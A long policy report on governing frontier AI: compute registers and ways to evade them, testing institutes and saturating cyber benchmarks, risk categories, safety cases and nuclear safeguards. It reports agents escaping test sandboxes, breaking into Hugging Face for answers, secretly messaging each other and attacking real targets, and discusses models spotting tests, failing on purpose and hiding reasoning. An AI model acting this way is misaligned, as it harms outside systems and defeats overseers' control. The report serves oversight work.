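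KEI's average wait for a treaty to enter into force is 3.4 years. If total AI computing capacity kept growing at its recent rate of 2.6-fold a year for that long, it would become about 26 times as large. Companies would have installed about 96% of that capacity after governments signed the treaty, so an inventory drawn up at signing would be nearly useless by the time it had legal force, even if every building on it was still standing.

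Growth may not continue at that rate. Having 30% more lithography machines each year isn't enough to sustain it, so the rest has to come from better chips and from AI taking a larger share of what fabs produce. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant.

The largest sites have grown even faster than the total. In August 2024 the largest had about 80,000 H100-equivalents. By late November 2026 the largest was Colossus 2, also in Memphis, with about 1,475,000. The record for computing at a single site has doubled every seven months, and the record for electrical power every ten. These rates imply that a megawatt supports about 40% more computing each year. If a rule defined large sites by their power, a site just below the limit could therefore hold nearly three times as much computing after three years.

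A data center's use can change faster than chip factories, data centers or power supply can be built. In May 2026 SpaceXAI agreed to give Anthropic access to its Colossus 1 data center. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic would get the site's entire capacity, more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 chips, within the month. Anthropic had planned for its business to grow tenfold in a year but was growing at an 80-fold rate. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) records Musk's statement that SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2. Musk also reserved the right to take back the computing capacity if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity.

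Satellite images would not have shown this, because the buildings, chips and cooling equipment stayed the same. Since the best chips suit most kinds of AI work, owners can also switch a site from training to inference, or run both at once. A duty that applies only to "training facilities" would therefore depend on how a site is used, which the operator can change within days and outsiders can't see.

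### A register of large sites

Suppose governments agree to keep a register of every AI data center designed for at least 100 megawatts of IT power, the electricity its computing equipment can use. The EU already requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report on their energy use, although for environmental reasons.

Epoch AI's list uses roughly the same 100-megawatt cutoff in the United States and a lower one elsewhere. At the end of November 2026 it had 99 sites, some still under construction. Epoch AI estimates that the list covers 46% of the world's working AI computing, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. If the missing sites are similar in size, the full number is about 215, with a range of 125 to 330. But many of the missing sites are probably too small for the register, so 100 to 250 is a more reasonable guess for the number it would include.

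The number of large sites added each year can be estimated from figures that Epoch AI published for 56 sites in June 2026. At recent large sites, 100,000 H100-equivalents need about 80 to 130 megawatts. One site had that much computing at the end of 2024. Another 10 reached that level in 2025, and 23 more had reached it or expected to by the end of 2026. Allowing for sites that Epoch AI hasn't found, a register might now gain about 50 a year, or one a week, which is few enough for an international office to visit.

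The same data give a rough idea of how early governments could spot a site. For 27 of the sites, Epoch AI has one entry with no working AI capacity and a later one with some. The median gap is about eight months, but it varies a great deal:

| Site | First entry, with no capacity | First capacity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | May 2025 | June 2025 | 6 weeks |
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | October 2025 | 8 months |
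| Google's Goodnight | May 2025 | June 2026 (expected) | 13 months |
| Google Fort Wayne | September 2024 | December 2026 (expected) | 27 months |
| Meta Hyperion | December 2024 | January 2028 (expected) | 3 years |

These gaps are minimums, since builders may have started work months before the first entry. If the rules required companies to register before clearing land, governments would usually have at least a year's notice. They would get much less for a converted factory like Colossus 1, perhaps four months, and there would be no cleared land to see.

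Governments could check what companies declared against satellite images. Free images show land clearing and new roofs. Sharper commercial images show the rows of cooling units, backup generators and electrical substation that distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and their fans to estimate how much power the computers use, and about 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* suggests such images as one of several ways to check compliance with future AI agreements.

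The method works less well for some data centers. Local governments in the United States often publish building and air quality permits, which identify owners and future plans, but those in many other countries don't. In China, a building often covers the substation. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, though Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips use more power.

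With a good register, governments would know where most large sites are, who owns them and roughly how much computing each could hold, but not who was using it. Epoch AI says that even a perfect analysis of a site can leave its users unknown, because developers often rent computing under secret contracts. The companies that specialize in frontier models used only a small share of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, so many registered sites would not be used to train such models. To find out what ran on the chips, inspectors would need access to the operator's records or the machines.

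### Fewer chips, or chips in more places

The 100-megawatt threshold is also too high to catch every large training run. A site just below it could hold about 100,000 H100-equivalents. If the chips ran at a third of their theoretical speed, they would perform about 5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, as many as xAI used for Grok 4. They would pass California's threshold of 10^26 operations in 18 days, and in about one day they could match the number Epoch AI estimates was used to train Kimi K2.5.

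Governments would have to lower the power threshold for monitoring to about 20 megawatts to catch any site able to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days. They would have many more sites to watch, and Epoch AI already finds that sites under 100 megawatts are easy to miss. They would also have to keep lowering the threshold as algorithms become more efficient.

Developers could also split one training run among several sites. They have preferred to keep the chips together because all the chips in a run normally exchange updates after every step. But Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centers in 2023. The same year, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their changes.

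A hypothetical example shows why this helps. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which a connection of 400 gigabits per second can send in 40 seconds. If a training step takes 10 seconds, sites that exchange updates after every step spend four-fifths of their time waiting, while exchanging updates every 500 steps cuts that to less than 1%. The sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which can make training less effective. But the method has worked outside a single company's network. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of it to train a model with 10 billion parameters on machines across three continents.

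A developer that wanted 600 megawatts could therefore use eight sites of 75 megawatts and stay off the register. Governments could add together all the sites that one company owns, much as SB 53 adds together affiliates' revenue. This would miss a developer that rented space from eight landlords, unless the landlords also had to report their customers. The rule would then depend partly on rental contracts, which change much faster than buildings.

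But spreading out the chips doesn't make them cheaper. Epoch AI puts the cost of servers and networking at about $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so a developer would need nearly $16 billion of equipment for those eight sites. Five companies design most of the world's AI chips, and few customers could place such an order without anyone noticing. A register of large chip purchases would therefore be a useful addition to a register of sites.

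Smaller orders are easier to hide. Epoch AI found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025. At $26 billion per gigawatt, those chips would equip about 115 megawatts, enough for one site just above the register's threshold.

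## Short-lived benchmarks and the institutions that test models before release

Even if governments found every large data center, someone would still have to test the models trained there to learn what they can do. Tests go out of date quickly, so a lasting rule would leave the choice of tests to a public testing institution. Britain and the United States have each had such an institution since 2023, and the British one has already replaced its methods several times.

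### How quickly models outgrow tests

Humanity's Last Exam became mostly solvable in 22 months. The best score was 8% when Phan and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in January 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored 74.2%. These scores overstate the improvement a little, because Claude Fable 5.2 could use tools and because the test's makers had rejected questions that the leading models of the time could answer.

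The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. It measures how often judges find the agent's work at least as good as the human professional's. The top score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% thirteen months later. The index still separates the leading models, but it may not do so for long. If the odds of success keep growing at the same rate, the top score will reach 90% in about ten more months. This estimate is rough because it rests on only two scores.

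Hacking tests are closer to what a safety rule would need, but some have become too easy just as quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, followed within months. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which SecurityWeek describes as measuring whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The table combines figures from noze's *GPT-6 Astra* and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Irregular is a private testing company whose FrontierCyber test uses real software and hardware.

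| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, using flaws from June–August 2026 | 11.5% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, easy tasks | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium tasks | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard tasks | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite tasks | 0% | 0% |

Some benchmark designs last longer than others. People constantly find new software flaws, so testers can easily refresh ExploitBench, and Astra still scored well below the maximum on the refreshed version. FrontierCyber lasts because its makers included tasks that no model could yet do. Its difficulty labels are only approximate, though, since Sol did slightly better on the hard tasks than on the easy ones.

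### The British institute's simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how well AI models can hack since 2023. It first questioned chatbots, then set "capture-the-flag" puzzles, in which a model breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

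Puzzles test one skill at a time, so AISI also built cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end by itself. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished it within weeks (The Decoder, *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*). A newer version of Mythos Preview then finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed Cooling Tower, an industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten (*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*).

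These networks had no defenders, and in April AISI had predicted that such ranges would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish the best models from one another. It then built a harder one, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The US security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had no weak route deliberately left for models to find. The models received a single goal, to gain administrative control of the research part of the network, and no instructions on how to do it.

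On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the median run as 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses about the defenses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

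AISI attaches several conditions to the result:

- It had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions.
- The network had automatic protection software, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders and responding.
- One Windows security feature was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onward.
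- The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, unlike most companies' networks.
- An error in setting up the router let the models forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network.

The router error matters most for interpreting the result because it let the models reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones, though they still had no passwords. The test therefore measured how well they could take over a network after an attacker had gained a foothold, and is weaker evidence of how well they could get in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

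Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and expected it to stay difficult for some time. But the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

Test designers who want a network to stay difficult now have to make it hard enough for models far better than any they can try it on. AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking ability was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to gentic.news. Suppose a team takes five months to build a network and wants it to stay difficult for another year. Over those 17 months, models would become roughly 12 times as capable at hacking at the newer rate, or roughly 4 times as capable at the older one.

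A solved test still has some use in a rule. If a treaty required strong security for any model that can take over a network like Zero Energy, the requirement would plainly apply to both Astra models. Saturation is a bigger problem when officials want to know which of two models is more dangerous, or how far a model's abilities extend beyond the test.

### Two institutes and a network, 2023 to 2026

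The British institute has outlasted all of these tests. The government created a taskforce on advanced AI in 2023 with £100 million, turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute remains a directorate of the science department, and its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It studied more than 30 frontier systems in about its first two years.

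The institute has also moved closer to the center of government. In September 2026 its new vice-chair, Jade Leung, became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Two months later the institute wrote directly to Prime Minister Andy Burnham. It told the government that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

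The American body has had a less steady history. The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024, far less than Britain had committed to its taskforce. In August 2024 the institute announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and made it industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI. It also renegotiated the two agreements to fit its own priorities, according to MeriTalk.

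On May 5, 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements cover testing before and after release and allow some of it in classified settings. Developers often provide versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a model could do if someone got around its protections. Experts from other agencies take part through a task force convened by CAISI. By the time these agreements were announced, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

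About a month later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out a new executive order on AI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* notes that the Journal relied on unnamed sources. The order had assigned the Treasury and two security agencies a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking ability. In a letter, Senator Ted Budd supported the security work but asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing where possible. He pointed out that CAISI's public reports had warned American businesses about security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

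CAISI could still test models during the reported pause, but the pause would matter a great deal for a treaty, because other governments could not rely on American findings they were not allowed to read, however good the tests were.

The two institutes also belong to a network that nine countries and the European Union launched in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network and both institutes have now dropped "safety" from their names, though model testing has continued under all three. The network lets members compare methods and run joint tests, but it can't require developers to submit models or members to share results.

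### What testers keep and what they rebuild

Access agreements have carried over best from one model generation to the next. An agreement can refer to a developer and its future models without naming any test, and NIST says its agreements leave room to respond quickly as AI advances. A new administration, rather than a new kind of model, forced a renegotiation in the United States. Reporting lines also don't depend on what is being tested, but a government can change them in a day, as the June order did.

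Experienced staff can use what they learned from one test to build the next, but they still need outside help as the tests get more realistic, which is why AISI turned to SpecterOps and the NCSC for Zero Energy. Each generation of models requires tests with new tasks, newer software and stronger defenses. Testers must also reconsider how much inference compute to allow. AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. AISI describes its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling" for the same reason.

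AISI had to rebuild part of its secure facility in 2026, though such facilities look as though they should last for many years. It had given agents internet access during hacking tests because a real attacker would have it, whereas Zero Energy's models had no internet access. In a small number of AISI's runs, agents used their access to act against real people and systems outside the test. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* that the agents ran on Anthropic and OpenAI models. AISI paused its most dangerous hacking tests, tightened its control of internet access, and began monitoring tests as they ran. It resumed most of the work around October 1, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

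A facility that can safely hold one generation of models may therefore be unsafe for the next. For weeks, the pause also left Britain less able to test for dangerous hacking abilities, when OpenAI needed only months to replace its flagship model. A treaty that relied on one institute would have had no substitute during those weeks, which is a practical reason to want several.

### Whether more time or more power would help

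Critics of pre-release testing say that institutions get too little time with each model. The June order asks American developers to submit their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. Twelve runs of Zero Energy at GPT-6 Astra's median speed would take about three weeks one after another, or a few days if testers ran them side by side. Testers therefore have time to run existing tests, but not to design a new one in response to something unexpected if that takes anything like the five months it took to design Zero Energy.

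The length of the window depends on legal power. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that David Sacks, an influential outside adviser to President Trump, had secured the shorter period in negotiations. Congress could require a longer one, or forbid release until testers had finished. But the speed of AI would still be a problem. Even 90 days would not be enough to build another Zero Energy, so institutes have to prepare their tests before they know what the next model can do.

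Another objection is that models may recognize when they are being tested. Anthropic and AISI both found that Claude Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model in tests that followed up the August incident, and that newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organizations disagree about why. Better training may have made the newer models safer, or the models may have realized they were being evaluated. A regulator would want to approve a model in the first case and might want to stop it in the second, but the test results look the same.

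Finding out whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested is mainly a scientific problem. Rapid progress in AI makes it worse because testers must keep disguising their tests from models that are better at recognizing them. Legal power would help only indirectly. An institute with a right to see training records and logs of ordinary use could compare a model's behavior in tests with its behavior elsewhere, but it would still need a reliable way to interpret the difference. A longer testing window wouldn't provide one.

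This objection applies less to tests of ability than to tests of behavior. A model that breaks into Zero Energy has shown that it can, whether or not it knew the network was a simulation. Whether a model recognizes such a test matters mainly when it fails, because it may have failed on purpose.

Developers also use their models internally before release, sometimes to write code or do research. A test just before release comes too late to prevent a theft or an accident during this internal use. This is a flaw in the rule, because legislators chose to make the duty to test apply at release. They could instead require testing before a company gives a model wide access to its own systems. CAISI's evaluations of unreleased models show that willing developers can hand over a model early. Faster development makes the flaw more serious, since a company may be using its next model internally while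 an institute tests the previous one.

Neither institute can force a developer to cooperate, and this is their most basic weakness. CyberScoop reports that British and American agencies have gained access to models before release through cooperation with the companies. A developer that expected a bad result could refuse, delay or offer a weaker version. AISI has so far reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, and says it expects to test other developers' models later. Until it does, nobody can say whether Anthropic's or Google's best models would do as well. A legal duty to provide models would fix this problem, which would remain even with more time.

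A legal duty to give testers access would have to be broad to improve on what they already get. Cooperative developers provide versions of their models without safeguards and discuss the test results with them. A law that guaranteed access only to "the model as released" would leave testers with less. OpenAI, for example, let AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra before release and then launched it with tighter protections, so testing the public version would have revealed much less about the model's abilities.

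Testers don't need permission to evaluate open-weight models, so CAISI could test DeepSeek V4 Pro without an agreement. AISI tested the same model and Zhipu's GLM-5.2, and found that their hacking abilities matched those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. But unless the developer shares a model early, testers can start only once the weights are public, and by then nobody can withdraw the model.

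## Whether risk categories and the duty to make a safety case have held steady

Testing a model helps regulators only if lawmakers have decided which dangers to test for and what developers must do about the results. Those who want rules to target slow-changing features of AI would name broad categories of risk and require developers to make a safety case. Governments have been listing the severe risks of AI since 2023, which is long enough to see how much the lists change.

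### Five lists of severe risks

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They divided the risks of frontier AI into intentional misuse and unintended problems of control, and said they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also mentioned disinformation and, as wider concerns, bias and privacy.

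In May 2024, the UK government and South Korea announced company commitments in Seoul that concerned "severe risks" but named none, so each company could choose its own. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU named specific risks in a statement published with *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They listed models that help non-state groups get chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight, but not cyberattacks.

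According to CSET, companies that sign the EU's 2025 Code of Practice must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other serious risks. The 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues covers eight risks, including effects on jobs and on people's autonomy. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered.

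President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has the shortest list of risk categories. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", and the only criterion is how good the model is at hacking.

| Risk | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | EU Code, 2025 | Safety Report, 2026 | US order, 2026 |
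|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes, as "biotechnology" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Manipulation or disinformation | Yes | Only as a way to evade oversight | Yes | Yes | No |
| Jobs and human autonomy | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Bias and privacy | As wider concerns | Privacy, as a principle | Not among the four | Dropped since 2025 | No |

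Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control each appear on four of the five lists. Nothing suggests that anyone removed a risk because the danger had passed. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their report to risks that arise at the frontier, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work, and the American order is mainly about protecting computer systems.

### What a lasting category can do

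Some of this stability comes from how general the words are. "Misuse" and "problems of control" cover almost any harm AI could do, so they would have lasted however the technology changed.

"Cyber risk" is narrower, but its meaning has changed a lot. British testers began in 2023 by asking chatbots questions about hacking, and models have since taken over a hardened test network by themselves. A developer could have dealt with much of the earlier risk by teaching its model to refuse requests for malicious code, but now it also has to stop the model from attacking real systems during tests. Regulators can still use the category to decide which experts to hire and which tests to commission, but not to judge how serious the danger is or what developers should do about it.

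The American order handles this fairly well. Its category is fixed, but officials choose the threshold and maintain the classified measurement behind it, so they can change both without a new order.

The ministers in Seoul were specific about loss of control, describing models that get around safeguards, deceive people, or copy and adapt themselves without human permission. At the time, this was mostly a prediction.

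### The incidents of July 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. The company was measuring how well they could hack, with some safeguards turned off. The models found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traced most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release. Agents that were supposed to work separately had been leaving one another messages since May. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not realize what it meant. The agents also persisted at hard tasks. About 93% of the tasks they discussed during the incident were ones that no OpenAI model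 had solved.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems, at three organizations in all. A configuration error had left the internet open, so the models did not have to break out, although their instructions said they had no access. The oldest of the three models involved kept attacking after it recognized that its target was real, while the newest stopped.

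*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers called the OpenAI incident the first real-world case of a loss-of-control scenario. OpenAI itself wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed". The incident fits a category the ministers had described two years earlier, models that get around safeguards. Their having anticipated a real danger is better evidence for broad categories than the continued use of a word like "misuse".

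Anthropic's incidents are harder to classify. In July the company considered them closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developer intends. A month later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a security failure and two alignment problems. The models had explained away signs that their targets were real, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. If a treaty required companies to report any "loss of control", Anthropic might have answered differently in July than in August about whether these incidents qualified.

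The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, had a similar problem. It covered the right category of risk, loss of control, but its definition was already out of date when two representatives introduced it on July 23. They cited the OpenAI incident as a reason for the bill. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that developers would have to report a loss of control only if it happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The OpenAI incident began inside a structured test, so the bill might not have required a report of it. The draft was dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the incident.

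Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of problematic behavior. Many came from tests designed to provoke such behavior, some were failed attempts, and most were not known to have caused harm outside the companies. Even so, an office expecting a few loss-of-control reports a year could not have read them all. It would need a severity threshold, which officials would have to revise as models changed.

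### How a safety case works and when it expires

A safety case consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. Suppose a company wants to sell access to a model called M:

- Claim: selling access to M will not make it meaningfully easier for a novice to make a biological weapon.
- Argument: M is too weak to help, because novices who use it do no better than novices who use a search engine.
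- Evidence: in a trial, both groups made equally poor plans.

The company then builds M2 and repeats the trial, and the novices using M2 do clearly better. It still has to defend the same claim, but it can't argue that the model is too weak. It might instead argue that M2's safeguards block dangerous requests, citing skilled testers who tried for weeks to get past them and failed. That argument would no longer work if somebody found a way around the safeguards, or if the company published M2's weights, which would let users remove the safeguards.

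Several companies reached this point in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that they released new models with extra safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The tests no longer showed that the models were safe, but they had not shown that they were dangerous either. A regulator that had to prove danger before acting might have been unable to act on these results, which is a strong reason to put the burden of proof on the developer.

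The July incidents can be read as failed safety cases for the tests themselves. Both companies turned off safeguards to measure what the models could do, which was safe only if the models could not reach the outside world. At Anthropic that assumption was false, and a check of the network would have shown it. At OpenAI the test environment had no direct internet access, but the models were capable enough to get out anyway. Rechecking the settings would not have fixed OpenAI's safety case, because the models had become too capable for it to hold. Anthropic now warns that even a test with only fictional targets can no longer be assumed to be low-risk.

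A safety case can also weaken when a model's abilities haven't changed. A developer might argue that it would catch a dangerous plan by reading the model's written reasoning. Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained models on their written reasoning in a fraction of its training runs. It tries to avoid this because it may teach a model to keep its actual reasoning out of what it writes. This mistake would have weakened any safety case that relied on reading the reasoning.

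A rule that requires safety cases must therefore specify when a developer has to make its safety case again. Obvious occasions include a new model, a serious incident, a new way around the safeguards, and the discovery of an error in training.

### What the state laws and the EU Code require

The American state laws require only part of a safety case. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a framework explaining how they take account of national and international standards, according to CalMatters' *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, and to update it every year (ZwillGen, 2025). New York's RAISE Act also requires a published framework, and Davis Polk notes that both states expect developers to explain how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. A new office will administer New York's law, which gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared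 with 15 days in California (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster.

These duties should outlast many model generations, because none depends on a particular test or training method. But a developer can comply by describing its process and then following it, even if the process is poor. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for federal AI rules, also doubts that anyone would notice a violation in California. Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicts that enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

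The EU Code comes closer to requiring a complete safety case, because a developer that signs it must defend the conclusion that its model's risks are acceptable as well as describe its process. The developer must analyze each risk it identifies, decide whether the risk is acceptable and, if it isn't, reduce and reassess it until it is. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that, before putting a model on the market, the developer must also send the EU's AI Office a report on the risks it found and what it did about them.

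The Code also sets a standard that can keep up with better methods without anyone amending the text. In *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories accept that they will often need measures that are at least "state of the art", unless they can conclusively rule out a risk with something less advanced. But the standard is only as good as the best methods available, and these may not be very good. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies. The median score was about 18%, and a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every point would get 54%.

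### How companies have changed their own frameworks

AI companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, and twelve had done so by March 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The companies that signed the Seoul commitments expected to revise their frameworks, saying the science was still evolving, and promised to explain any changes publicly. This is sensible because a framework unchanged since 2023 would now be as outdated as a law unchanged since then. Some revisions have made frameworks easier to compare. One developer's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) uses the same four main risk categories as the EU Code.

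Companies that are free to improve their frameworks can also weaken them. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI accuses all three leading developers of retreating from their safety promises, or finding ways around them, within about two years, and adds that no outside rule prevented this. ARI doesn't list the episodes, so we can't tell from its account alone whether the companies were lowering their standards or replacing commitments that no longer made sense. Outsiders find this hard to settle because, according to the assessment of twelve frameworks, many commitments were too vague for a reader to tell whether a company had kept them.

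Competition is another possible reason for a developer to retreat from its commitments. Anthropic distinguishes between what a company can do alone and what needs coordination between industry and government to prevent a race to the bottom. It doesn't offer this distinction as an excuse for changing its framework, but a developer may well hesitate to keep a burdensome promise that its rivals never made.

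Companies also became stricter in some ways after July. OpenAI announced tighter requirements for alignment throughout a model's development, and in September it paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Anthropic asked outside testers to confirm that each test environment is sealed and that each task can be solved, since models are more likely to look for a workaround when a task is impossible. Both companies made these changes without a new law, and reversing them would not necessarily be illegal.

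In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, ARI proposes letting developers write their own frameworks while the government sets minimum standards and checks compliance. Congress would write five categories of risk into law. Four closely match the EU Code's, and the fifth is automated AI research, which is not a separate risk in any of the five lists above. Regulators could add categories but could not remove them on their own. They would update the standards regularly and could relax a technical requirement if safety researchers found a better method, but they could never accept a lower margin of safety than before.

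This would prevent quiet retreats, but regulators would have to compare the safety margins of very different models, which they don't yet have good ways to do. Ashwini Vaishnaw, an Indian government minister, wrote in a foreword to the 2026 Safety Report that the world's frameworks for managing AI risk are still immature and have few quantitative benchmarks.

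## What nuclear safeguards and arms control show about rules tied to physical things

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Its inspectors have had numerical benchmarks for about half a century, and the main numbers have not changed. The agency's rules refer to physical quantities, such as kilograms of uranium and plutonium. Governments have also made treaties about missiles and poisonous chemicals. Under one of the missile agreements, they kept counting the same objects while each became several times more dangerous.

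### Accounting for nuclear material

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium is more than 99% uranium-238, so bomb makers have to enrich it, or raise its share of uranium-235. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a chemical process separates it from the used fuel.

Most countries have an agreement with the IAEA that covers all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Each country declares what it has, and inspectors check the declaration by taking the stock at the start of a period, adding what arrived, subtracting what left, and comparing the result with what is there. If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg, it should have 110 kg. If inspectors find only 107 kg, the other 3 kg is "material unaccounted for". This figure is rarely zero, because measurements are imprecise and some material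 sticks to the equipment.

Inspectors use the "significant quantity" to decide how large a gap matters. The IAEA's 2022 *Safeguards Glossary* defines it as roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. The glossary also estimates how long a country would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts. The shorter that time, the sooner inspectors must be able to notice a theft.

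| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These times assume that the country has already built the necessary factories and tested the bomb's other components.

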